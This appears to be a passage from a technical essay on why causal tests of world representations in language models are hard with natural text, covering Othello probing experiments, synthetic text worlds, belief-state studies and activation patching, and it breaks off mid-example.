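# Why causal tests of world representations are hard in natural text

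## What a causal test of a world representation needs

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the start of a passage. Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts well keeps something like a record of the situation the passage describes, including where each object is, or relies only on statistics about which words tend to follow which. The facts that hold in the described situation make up its *world state*, and an internal record of them is a *world representation*.

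The most convincing way to look for a world representation is a causal test. A researcher finds the numbers inside the model that seem to represent some fact about the situation, changes them to represent a different fact, and checks whether the model's predictions change as the new fact requires. This can work remarkably well with models of board games, because the rules determine which predictions should change. It is much harder with *natural text*, which people write for their own purposes, and the reasons are easiest to see from a case where the test succeeded.

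### From tokens to predictions

A model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer takes two steps. An attention step carries information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the vector at "passport" a few words earlier. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also do, a layer that receives h passes on

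h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to a running sum, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added, which complicates changing an activation at a middle layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the attention and MLP steps that stay fixed once training ends, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This is the only objective, and no training label marks the words as descriptions of objects in places.

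### Reading a variable and using it

A *world variable* is one component of the world state that can take different values, such as the location of a passport. To find out whether activations carry it, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes an activation h and guesses the value of the variable. In the simplest case the probe is linear:

guess = softmax(Wh + b).

Here W and b are numbers the researcher fits on examples with known answers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the probe does well on new examples, the value can be recovered from the activation.

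A probe that recovers the world state from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network whose activations have two parts. One contains the world state, but later layers use only the other. A probe could score perfectly on this network even though the network's predictions don't depend on the world state. This is plausible in practice because activations have so many dimensions that some linear map will often recover some simple fact about the world, whether or not later computation depends on it.

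*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's standard review of the method (2021), listed the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, by splitting the activations it reads into thousands of component features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own true-or-false answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between probe and model. On trials where the model had just given a wrong answer, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct one 74% of the time.

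So a probe gives a researcher a hypothesis, and testing it takes an *intervention*, or edit, which is a deliberate change to the activations made to see how the output changes. Some philosophers make a causal role part of the definition of "representation". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take up the criterion that an internal feature represents a thing only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour towards that thing.

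### The Othello experiments

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. It starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Players take turns placing a disc, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, in order, such as E3, D3, C4.

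In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on such lists. It had eight layers, activations of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that start occupied. The larger of their two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither the board nor the rules appeared in the data. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memory of particular games could not explain this, because a model trained without the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

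Next, the team trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a nonlinear probe computed the board and the model did not.

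Then came the edit. The team held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x instead, in small steps of the form

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size and L measures how far the probe's reading of x is from the board that the researcher wants. They repeated this until the probe reported the same board with one disc changed. They edited only the activations at the most recent move, but at every layer from a chosen one upwards. A single edit tended not to last. In one case that they show, the flipped disc was back to its old colour one layer later, since that layer still drew on untouched information, and only repeated edits made the change stick.

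The rules of the game determine which moves the model should predict after an edit. After E3, D3, C4 it is White's turn, and the legal moves are B3, B5, F3 and F5. Suppose the edit turns the disc on C4 from black to white, which makes the legal moves F3, F4 and F5. A model that relies on its internal board should then stop predicting B3 and B5 and start predicting F4, even though the moves in its input have not changed. The team scored each edit by taking the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. A model that still used the original board would make two or four errors here, depending on which three of the original four moves it ranked highest.

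The experiment covered 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The unreachable boards are the harder test, because no game in the training data could have led to them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then repeated the experiment on the same model with a simpler probe and a simpler edit.

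| Experiment | Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | one disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | one disc flipped | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | one disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues got a simpler probe to work by changing the labels. Linear probes had reached only about 75% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, but they reached over 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. In hindsight, this is the natural way to track the game, since the model uses the same weights on both players' turns. Using a linear probe also removed most of the worry that the probe itself was working out the board state. To edit that state, they could now multiply a single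 vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" by a constant and add it to the activation at each layer.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model has some shortcut for late positions. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112. A successful edit therefore shows that the model uses its board representation, but the model may also reach the same answer in other ways.

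Later work on game models gives mixed evidence. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on several variants of the game and found that a probe for one variant could be used to edit boards of another almost as well as the right probe. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for move sequences that lead a board-game model to make illegal predictions. It found that the probe's output stayed closer to the true board than the predictions did, and concluded that the causal link between the probe's output and the predictions was weak. This comparison also requires knowing the true board.

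### Four advantages of a board game

Compare a passage of the kind that language models usually read:

> Maria put her passport in the desk drawer. She went out to buy a newspaper. Tom moved the passport to the suitcase. That evening, when the taxi came, Maria asked whether they had everything.

Suppose a probe on a model outputs "suitcase" as the passport's location at the end of this story, and a researcher edits the activations until the probe outputs "drawer". This experiment resembles flipping C4 in Othello, but Othello has four properties that the story lacks.

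In Othello, the moves determine the state of the board. A short program can replay any list of moves and return the colour of every disc, so the researcher has a correct label for each position in 20 million games. No program does this for the story. Most readers will conclude that the passport is in the suitcase at the end, and they are probably right, but several hours pass between the third sentence and the fourth, and Tom could have taken it out again. Whoever labels the story has to judge what the writer left unsaid. This is easy for four plain sentences, but two careful labellers could well disagree about a chapter of a novel.

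The state of an Othello board is also distinct from any single token. In the opening above, the disc on D4 starts black, turns white after D3 and black again after C4, but there is no token for D4, so the model has to work out the disc's colour. (Whether a square is empty, by contrast, is a linear function of the moves so far, because a square is empty until its token appears.) In the story, the word "suitcase" appears in the text. A probe that returns "suitcase" may be reading the passport's location or just the most recent place word, and an edit along that probe's direction might only make the word "drawer" more likely.

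The number of variables is another difficulty. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible values each, and together with whose turn it is they determine the legal moves. A researcher can flip one disc and specify that the other 63 squares stay the same. Nobody can write a complete list of what stays the same in the story. It would include the contents of the drawer, the location of the suitcase, what Maria thinks (she was out when Tom moved the passport) and what Tom was doing. These variables also depend on one another. If the passport is in the drawer after all, either Tom never moved it or somebody put it back. Maria and Tom would answer her question differently in the two cases, and the edit does not specify which one the researcher meant. Kenneth Li, the first author of the 2022 experiment, conceded the general point in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models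 or just surface statistics?* (2023). He wrote that in Othello the team knew the form of the state and the rules beforehand, whereas for real language models researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model.

Finally, the rules of the game determine which outputs are right. The game engine returns the legal moves for the edited board, so it serves as an *answer key*, an independent rule or record of what the model should output after an edit. In the passport story, by contrast, no rule excludes continuing with Tom patting the suitcase, Maria running back to the desk, "I think so", or a remark about the rain, and most of these are compatible with either location. If the edited model continues with "I think so", that output counts as neither a success nor a failure. At best, the researcher can expect the edit to make some continuations likelier and others less likely, by an amount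 that no one can calculate in advance. The researcher could append "The passport is in the" and look at the next word. That would give a clear answer, but it asks for the variable outright, which makes the finding less interesting according to one definition.

### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed the definition in 2025 to give debates about "world models" a shared meaning for the term. A world W gives rise to data X through an observation function α. In the passport story, W is the situation, X is the text, and α is the process of writing it down. The network computes an output Y from X. Cutting the network at some layer splits this computation into f₁, which maps X to the activations Z, and f₂, which maps Z to Y. A world model M is a simplified picture of W, such as a list of objects and places, and it has to satisfy conditions on each side of the cut. The sign ∘ denotes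 function composition, so g ∘ f₁ applies f₁ first and then g.

| Term | Condition | Case it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| World model | φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α for a simple map φ₁ from W to M and a simple probe g from Z to M | a probe so complex that it does the work itself |
| Learned | no equally simple function h from X to M with h = g ∘ f₁ | a variable that one can read straight off the input |
| Emergent | no simple function h from Y to M with h ∘ f₂ = g | a variable that the task itself asks for |
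| Causally complete | some φ₂ from M to Y with φ₂ ∘ g = f₂ | any influence on the output from outside M |
| Causal | some φ₂ from M to A with h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where h maps the output Y to one varying aspect A of it | a variable that later layers ignore |

The first line requires that M read from the activations match M read from the world. "Simple" means belonging to a class of functions chosen beforehand, such as linear ones. For φ₁, which starts from the real world, it may only mean that a person could do the labelling. In practice, all the equations hold approximately. Complete causality is hard to achieve outside toy problems, so the last line is the relevant one for language models. The definition also allows for a *local* world model, which meets the conditions only for some part of W, and the paper suggests that general-purpose systems will probably have only local ones.

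In Othello, the colours of the discs pass the test for a learned model because they can't be computed as a linear function of the moves. Whether a square is empty can be computed that way, so it fails the test. In the causal condition, A is the set of legal moves, and the rules of the game define φ₂.

The passport example meets these requirements less well. A simple function of the words might well return "suitcase", and then the variable would not count as learned. Ending the prompt with "The passport is in the" makes the variable part of the output, so it does not count as emergent. If the researcher leaves the story as it is, the variable may pass both tests, but someone then has to choose an aspect A of the freely generated prose that depends on where the passport is, and say how it depends on it. The definition requires this information but doesn't specify it. Causal tests are therefore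 hard in natural text partly because the requirements conflict. The more directly a prompt elicits a variable, the easier the edit is to score, but the less it shows about what the model computes unprompted.

Three lines of research try to run the causal test on language models anyway. One generates text from a simulated world, so the state behind every sentence is recorded. Another gives pretrained models prompts made by filling slots in a fixed sentence pattern, and replaces part of the activations on one prompt with the corresponding part from another (an *interchange intervention*). A third uses only text that people wrote, so it needs another source for the correct answers. An objection to all three is that a model trained on the writings of countless people contains no single world, so there is no fact about what it should output after someone edits "the" world state.

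## First approach: text generated from a world whose state is known

The most direct way to know the state of the world a text describes is to build the world first and generate the text from it. In a *synthetic text world*, a program records every relevant fact while the text describes what happens, so the researcher has correct labels for a probe and a standard for scoring edits.

A record also makes failed edits informative. If an edit to the passport's location barely changes the model's continuation, the edit may have missed the representation, the model may not have one, or the continuation may fit both locations. In a synthetic world, the researcher can rule out the last explanation and can also change the world itself to see what difference that makes.

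### Beakers and rooms

Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tried this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, a year before Kenneth Li led the Othello experiments. They used two pretrained models, BART and T5, with 139 million and 220 million weights, which is small by current standards. Both models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole passage at once, so its vector for an early word can include information from later words. The decoder then writes a continuation from the encoder's vectors.

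The first of their two worlds, Alchemy, is a row of seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text opens with a description in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has...") and continues with instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix. The dataset records what every beaker contains after each instruction. The second world comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games with rooms, doors, chests and keys. Its texts alternate between a player's commands and the game's replies. The team fine-tuned the models, training them further to continue these texts, and then froze the weights.

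They described a state as a set of propositions, such as "the chest contains the key". The idea comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats a text as narrowing down the possible situations. A proposition is true if it holds in every remaining situation, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. After "The only thing in the chest is an old key", it is true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains the apple, although the sentence never mentions an apple. Whether somebody has eaten the apple is unknown.

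Nothing is unknown in Alchemy, because the opening lists all the contents and every instruction has one result. In TextWorld, the player may never have opened the chest. The game engine records what is true, but not what a reader of the transcript could know. The team therefore trained another BART model to predict the true propositions from transcripts and labelled a proposition "unknown" when that model was unsure, so some of the labels came from a language model.

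The probe works by comparing vectors. For Alchemy, it takes each possible content of a beaker, writes it as a sentence ("the second beaker has 3 red"), runs the sentence through the same encoder and averages the result into a vector p. It also averages the encoder's vectors at the words that describe that beaker in the text, which gives e. Its answer is the content with the highest value of

p · (We + b),

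where training fits only W and b. The words it reads are those of the opening description, yet it has to give the final contents. This can only work if the encoder has added the effects of later instructions to the vectors for earlier words. The colour word turned out to be the most informative. The description of a different beaker was almost useless.

| Method | Alchemy: complete states | Alchemy: single beakers | TextWorld: complete states | TextWorld: single objects or pairs |
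|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on fine-tuned T5 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 4.3% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 94.3% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 0.0% | 32.4% | 1.8% | 81.8% |

The 14.3% reflects a strict standard, since a complete state counts as correct only if every proposition in it is correct. The figures for single beakers are less impressive than they look, because always guessing "no change" is right for 62.7% of beakers. In the error analysis, which covers BART and is more useful here, the probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that had not changed and 44.6% of those that had. It got more than half of the changed beakers right, while guessing "no change" would get all of them wrong. Its error rate also rose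 from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model. A full BART decoder trained to write out the final state from the same encoder vectors got 53.5% of complete Alchemy states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe on BART. But a decoder that powerful might also compute part of the state itself.

### Splicing two encodings

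To test whether the models use this information, the team built pairs of texts with the same opening. The first text ends with an instruction to empty one beaker, say beaker 1, and the second ends with an instruction to empty beaker 2. The team ran both texts through the encoder, then replaced the first text's vectors at the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The combined vectors don't come from any single text. If the vectors at each description encode that beaker's current contents, the combination represents a situation in which both beakers are empty.

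The decoder then generated the next instruction from the mixture. The rules of the world determine which instructions are acceptable, since nobody can drain, pour or mix the contents of an empty beaker. When T5 decoded from the first text's encoding, 37.9% of its instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, often because they involved other beakers. When it decoded from the mixture, 75.4% were consistent. For BART, the share rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

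Even a perfect edit would not have reached 100%, because the models also made errors without any edit. T5's output was consistent with the one empty beaker in each original text 93.0% and 87.2% of the time. If these errors were independent, a model that treated both beakers as empty would be consistent with both about 81% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% for BART. By this rough standard, the edit worked nearly as well as it could in T5 but fell well short in BART.

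Instructions written by people are hard to score by program because people refer to beakers in many ways. To score a sentence like "now do the same with the one next to it", a program would first have to understand it. So for this experiment the team replaced the human-written instructions with synthetic ones that follow a fixed template, in which a program can easily find the action and the beaker. They also had to fine-tune the model on the synthetic instructions so that its output would follow the template. The causal result therefore comes from a different dataset and a differently trained model than the probe results in the table.

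This difference probably matters, because an edit that works on the synthetic text may have less effect on the human-written instructions, where the state is harder to recover. The BART probe recovered 35.9% of complete states on the synthetic text, compared with 7.6% on the human-written instructions, and the information was spread over more words of each description in the synthetic text. The edit also can't separate two variables that always occur together in these texts. For example, the description of beaker 2 in the second text might encode that the beaker is empty, or only that somebody has just drained it.

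Later results on these models were mixed. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis that built on the Alchemy setup, judged the model by its predictions instead of a probe and reported results contrary to those of the 2021 paper. It found that supplying the true state during training improved both state prediction and language modelling. Belinda Li, in *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models* (2023), pointed out that a model may write an incoherent sentence because it inferred the wrong state, or because it inferred the right one and wrote something inconsistent with it. A recorded state makes it possible to tell which happened. When the model had inferred the wrong state, training on 500 state annotations sometimes helped as much as training on 1,000 to 9,000 additional texts. In May 2026, *Do Language Models Track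 Entities Across State Changes?* noted that still nobody had studied the mechanism behind state changes in models larger than toy models.

### Changing what the actions mean

The splice experiment tests how changing a model's activations affects its output. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) instead asked how the world behind the training text affects the activations.

Their world is an 8-by-8 grid with a robot that can move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training text gives a program of six to ten actions and the grids before and after it runs, but none of the grids in between. The team described this data with a *structural causal model*, a diagram of which variables determine which others. In this model, each grid and the action that follows it determine the next grid. They then trained a transformer with 350 million weights on a million such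 texts, and trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

As in Othello, the probe might be computing the state itself, here by simulating the robot from a list of the actions. Training a second language model in a world where the actions mean something else would test this, but it would take a lot of compute. Jin and Rinard instead kept the model and trained a second probe on the states of an imaginary world, where "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward, and "move" makes it turn right. This world is exactly as hard to simulate as the real one, so a probe that computes the states entirely by itself should do equally well on both.

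Write acc(A, B) for the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from world A and the probe has to report the states of world B. With M for the real world and M′ for the imaginary one, the measure is

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

The method requires M′ to be no harder than M in two senses: acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). If the difference is positive, the second condition implies that acc(M, M) is also greater than acc(M′, M), so a model trained in the imaginary world would have supported a worse readout of the real one. The compute-intensive experiment was meant to test this.

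For states after six to ten actions, which the model had seen as final grids in training, probes with one and two hidden layers were right about 48% and 51% of the time. In the comparison, the language model accounted for 12 and 15 percentage points of that accuracy. For states at other depths, raw accuracy was higher, at about 52% and 58%, but the model accounted for only 4 and 7 points. A researcher with only the raw figures would have wrongly concluded that the model contributed more at these other depths.

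The result also depends on the choice of imaginary world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "left" and "right", the difference was about zero, because the robot's path usually became its mirror image. They treat a zero as uninformative and a single positive result from a valid comparison as sufficient, which makes the hypothesis easier to confirm than to refute. The method provides evidence that the world shaped the activations, but the team did not edit the activations to test whether later layers use them.

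### Belief states in hidden Markov models

Grids and beakers have definite contents, whereas a reader of the passport story is often unsure. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple world that includes this uncertainty. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, η. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, then on seeing x the observer updates η to

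η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three states, or positions in the cycle, a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random bit. The observer now believes that the next token will be a random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the following token will be 0.

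Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on tokens from such processes. For a process with three states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and a linear map from the 64-number activations reproduced that pattern. Another process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the beliefs read from the activations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the activations held information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes into one stream of integers and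 found a separate belief for each. These beliefs took up about 10 dimensions, whereas a joint representation would take up 242.

The 2024 study didn't edit the beliefs it found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so on the same trained network, and chose it because the correct output after any edit is known exactly. The standard linear probe read the belief states almost perfectly, but edits made with it had virtually no effect on the output. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations (the directions in which they vary independently of one another), a probe fitted to n examples has the weight

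w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance with the belief, σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and λ is a penalty on large weights. The standard probe has λ = 0, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a minute correlation. One direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weights. With λ = 0.1, the probe's readings were about 40 times less accurate, but the error in the output after an edit fell from 0.214 to 0.002.

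This is perhaps the best argument for synthetic worlds. In natural text, a researcher who saw the first result could reasonably have concluded that the network has the information but doesn't use it. Here, researchers could trace the failure to the probe because they had an exact answer key.

Other edits in this setting worked well. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two hidden processes that influence each other, then replaced the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and producing the exact prediction, although such edits were less effective for some other processes.

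How much the tokens reveal about the state also matters. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) used the same four hidden states at three levels of difficulty and replaced one activation with another from a different sequence. If the model uses the state, a replacement from a different state should change the output more than one from the same state. The difference between the two changes, measured as a divergence between output distributions, was 0.227 when tokens revealed a lot about the state, 0.072 at the middle level and 0.002 when they revealed little. Most variables in a story are probably closer to the last case, since few of the words carry any information about where the passport is. Probe results also need caution, because in the same experiments the beliefs could be read out nearly as well from an untrained network as from a trained one.

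All of these networks learned from artificial sequences alone. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used six pretrained models, prompting them with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process, such as "F Q V F Q". The models learned the pattern from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Edits to the last ten positions shifted the predictions towards the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief did not. But a belief state also determines the probabilities of the next token, so the edits may have worked by changing a stored prediction, as the team acknowledges.

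Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, got less uniform results from similar prompts. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the belief could sometimes be read from the first few layers even though replacing the whole activation there failed to steer the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, probes read the belief well, but no edit steered the prediction. They conclude that language models approximate the right answer from a limited window of recent tokens rather than carrying out full Bayesian updating. Balcells and colleagues interpret their results as approximate Bayesian prediction, but their accuracy figures are compatible with both views, because for most of their processes Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last few letters.

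### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking prose

Letters from a Markov process don't look like language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) combines a known hidden variable with varied English. A "teacher" model, Gemma-2-2B, writes the text while a program adds one of eight vectors to its activations. This technique, called steering, makes some words slightly more likely and others slightly less. The vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of component directions. Jerpelea chose eight that were unrelated to one another and whose influence would be hard for a reader to spot.

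The active vector is the hidden variable, and its eight values form a ring. At each token it stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so a value lasts about 20 tokens on average. The program made 400,000 documents this way, each 256 tokens long. A "student" transformer with 110 million weights then learned from the documents alone, with no information about the steering.

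Because the program controls the steering, it can calculate exactly what an ideal reader would believe. This *Bayesian observer* knows how the variable moves around the ring, and also how likely the teacher was to write each token under each of the eight vectors. After token xₜ, its probability for value j is

bₜ(j) ∝ Teacherⱼ(xₜ | earlier text) · Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) Tᵢⱼ.

The sum carries the previous belief one step round the ring, and the first factor gives more weight to the values under which the teacher was likely to write xₜ. The calculation is exact only if earlier steering affects later tokens solely through the visible text. A transformer normally stores and reuses results from earlier positions, so Jerpelea had the teacher recompute them from the text without steering at every token.

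Each token carries so little evidence that even the ideal observer identified the current value only 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the student identified it 57.7% of the time (chance is 12.5%) and predicted the observer's full beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

Two control students help to interpret this result. The first learned from text that the teacher wrote without steering. Its probe still identified the current value more often than chance, because the eight directions also occur in ordinary language, but it matched the observer's beliefs poorly. The second learned from text steered with the same eight vectors, except that the variable could jump from any value to any other. Its probe reached an accuracy of 52% and an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. Most of the main student's score therefore comes from recognising the effects of the vectors, and only the remaining 0.08 of R² points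 to knowledge of how the variable moves. The main student and this second control also scored the same before the variable's first move in a document, when knowledge of the ring can't help, which supports this reading.

Jerpelea also averaged the student's activations for each of the eight values, using only the tokens before the first move. In one plane of the activation space, these averages formed a rough circle in the right order. The true order fit best out of all 2,520 ways to arrange eight values on a ring, while for both control students it ranked near the middle.

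The study included no causal test of the student, so nobody knows whether the student's predictions depend on the belief that the probe reads. The design could support such a test because the teacher's word probabilities under each vector are available. A researcher could change the student's belief from one value to another and use those probabilities to calculate how the student's next-word probabilities should shift. The shift would be small, since steering adds only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token (a fair coin flip carries about 0.7), and the student's other errors might hide it.

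### What each design gives up

A recorded state always has a cost, but the designs pay it in different ways.

| Design | Text | Model | Scored edits? | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy, probe | human-written instructions after a fixed opening | pretrained, then fine-tuned | no | vocabulary and open-endedness |
| Alchemy, splice | instructions from a template | pretrained, then fine-tuned on the template | yes | also human wording |
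| Robot on a grid | grids and five action names | trained from scratch | no | English and pretraining |
| Hidden Markov model, new network | arbitrary symbols | trained from scratch | yes | language and pretraining |
| Hidden Markov model, existing network | two or three letters | pretrained | yes | language |
| Planted variable | varied English from a steered model | trained from scratch | no | a variable with meaning, and pretraining |

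The lost vocabulary matters because the record covers only what the designer thought to include. An Alchemy text can't describe somebody knocking over a beaker, so the experiment can't test how a model handles events outside the rules. The texts also lose the open-endedness of natural text, because a continuation can be scored only if it is a legal action or a token from a short list.

Findings about a network trained only on one small world may not hold for a language model pretrained on the web. Learning the world's rules helps the small network predict its training data, which may contain few other regularities. A web-trained model must predict recipes, contracts and jokes with the same weights, and tracking objects may improve its predictions little. The experiments with letter sequences avoid this problem by using a pretrained model, but they test how it adapts to an unfamiliar code,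 which may have little to do with how it processes a story.

Jerpelea's variable has no meaning a reader could name, partly by design. If its eight values had been places where a passport could be, the teacher would already have learned patterns in how passports move, and those could have produced a ring in the student's activations. The exact calculation also requires machine-written text, because nobody can look up how likely a human author was to choose each word. Jin and Rinard's method has a similar limit, since the researcher must say what the text would have been if the world had worked differently. They ask what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

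Researchers can recover some of what is lost by starting from facts about the real world. A later section describes one example, a semi-synthetic corpus based on the Wikidata database. Or they can give up the simulated world, take a pretrained model as it is, and control only the wording of the prompt.

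## Second approach: templated prompts given to pretrained models

In a synthetic world, researchers know the true state of the world, but they usually can't study the model they care about as it is, because the network has to be trained, or at least trained further, on artificial text. Templated prompts mostly avoid this problem. The researcher fills the slots of a pattern such as "[person] put the [object] in the [place]", gives the result to a language model already trained on web text, usually without changing its weights, and looks at the next word it predicts.

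The answer key comes from a small program, or causal model, that the researcher writes. For a prompt with two people and two objects, a few lines of code can compute the answer from the text, including every intermediate step. The researcher can then change one intermediate value, run the remaining steps, and get the answer that should follow. If a matching change inside the language model produces the same answer on many prompts, the model probably has a corresponding step. The design is strong because it tests a pretrained model on English words, the answer key is exact, and the program sometimes predicts an answer that neither the researcher nor the model would have given without the edit.

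### Swapping activations between two prompts

The standard edit is the *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a *base* prompt and a *source* prompt, replaces some activations in the base run with the corresponding ones from the source run, and lets the base run finish. Unlike the Othello edits, this needs no probe, because the model produces the new activations when it runs on the source prompt.

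The passport story can be cut down to a template with two versions:

> Base: Maria put the passport in the drawer. Tom put the ticket in the suitcase. The passport is in the

> Source: Tom put the ticket in the backpack. Maria put the passport in the cupboard. The passport is in the

A program for this task first finds the sentence that mentions the object in question and stores that sentence's number as K. It then stores the place named in sentence K as the answer, A. In the base, K is 1 and A is "drawer". In the source, K is 2 and A is "cupboard".

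| Value copied from source to base | Program's answer |
|---|---|
| none | drawer |
| A | cupboard |
| K | suitcase |

Copying K is the more informative test. The program now takes the place from the second sentence of the base and answers "suitcase", which is wrong for both prompts. If a model also answers "suitcase" after a swap, the swap can't have just copied over the source's answer.

Suppose the model's activation at the last word had only three numbers, and the first was −1 when K is 1 and +1 when K is 2. If the base activation is (−1, 0.4, 0.7) and the source activation is (+1, 0.9, −0.2), swapping K gives (+1, 0.4, 0.7), and the later layers should go on to produce "suitcase". Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a variable usually lies along some combination of them, called a subspace. The general formula is

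h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base,

where the matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and I is the identity matrix. The first term inserts the source's value, and the second keeps everything else from the base. Setting P = I swaps the whole activation.

### Finding the right subspace

Researchers rarely know P in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* to learn it. The method rotates both activations with a matrix R, exchanges the first k coordinates, and rotates the result back. In the formula above, P = RᵀDR, where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts R so that the model's output after a swap matches the program's, while the model's weights stay fixed.

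Their small example shows why the rotation matters. A network receives p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to decide whether both are true. It computes

h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20° and h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°,

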